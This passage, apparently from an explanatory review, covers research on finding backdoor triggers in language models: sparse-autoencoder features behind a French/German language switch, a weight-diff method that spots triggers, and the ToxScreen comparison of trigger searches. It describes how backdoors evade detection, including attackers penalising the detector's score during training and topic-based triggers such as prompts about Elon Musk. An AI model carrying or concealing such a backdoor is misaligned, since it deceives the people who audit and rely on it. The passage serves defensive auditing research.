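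They then changed the features while the model was writing. Removing a feature on triggered prompts tests whether it is necessary for the switch, and adding it on ordinary prompts tests whether it is sufficient. The same two tests apply to parts of an input.

In one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, features in all three locations examined could identify triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. But one perfect detector in the attention output had almost no effect on the language of the response. Adding features from that location produced French for 1% of prompts, and removing them did not reduce language switching. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Removing the selected features there cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them to ordinary prompts produced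 French 89% of the time.

For German, removing the selected residual features cut the success rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to ordinary prompts did not produce German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model had seen too little German for one feature to make it produce German. However, an autoencoder they trained for the same layer on text without the triggers found a feature that produced German for 93% of ordinary prompts. Finding a controlling feature therefore depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. In the last layer, some features responded to the choice of French instead of causing it, and removing them did not stop the switch.

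A feature may play a part even if removing it changes nothing, because the same signal can travel by several routes. A trigger's mechanism can also overlap with the model's normal abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for each trigger with the ten most important for ordinary use of the same language. Three to six heads were in both groups, so disabling the trigger's heads could also damage the model's ordinary use of French or German.

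*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows the same gap between detection and control in a model's weights. Its method compares a suspect model with the model it was fine-tuned from and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. It then checks which tokens stand out compared with several clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, without running the suspect model.

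However, restoring all the weights that the method examines to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the backdoor didn't depend on the changes that revealed the trigger. An attacker could also hide these changes by penalising the method's score during training, without reducing attack success.

An auditor should treat an unusual feature, attention pattern or weight change as a clue to the trigger. Before calling it the cause of the behaviour, the auditor has to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. The search for a minimal pattern does this kind of test on the input by removing some tokens and keeping others, but it doesn't show how the model uses the tokens that remain.

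### ToxScreen and the backdoors that searches miss

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to compare ways of finding triggers. They assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

The simplest method, which worked best, inserts about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranks these candidates by how often they produce the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This test is easier than a real audit because the researchers put the trigger on the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor would have to think of a trigger such as "the year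 is 2027" before testing it.

Gradient-guided searches never recovered a trigger. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that make many models comply with harmful requests, much as a search for an image trigger can end in adversarial noise. Jailbreaks also make the simple ranking harder to interpret. In one Llama model, the planted trigger worked 97% of the time, but a typical random token worked 53%. In a Qwen model where jailbreaking was easier than activating the backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th.

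Hughes and colleagues separated many of the jailbreaks from the triggers by measuring how strongly changes in the input affect the link between the model's weights and a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers usually weakened this effect by at least 20%, while most jailbreak strings did not. But they averaged the results for planted triggers over different attacks, which could hide individual failures.

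Another planted trigger was defined by its meaning and consisted of various names for Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither was among the planted phrases. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the attacker intended, so even a correct description of the planted trigger would have missed some phrases that activated the backdoor.

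Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. The hardest backdoor to find by searching for tokens makes a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt is about him. The prompt needs no special phrase and can refer to him by name or as "the Tesla CEO". An auditor who doesn't already suspect that Musk is the target has no particular reason to test prompts about him.
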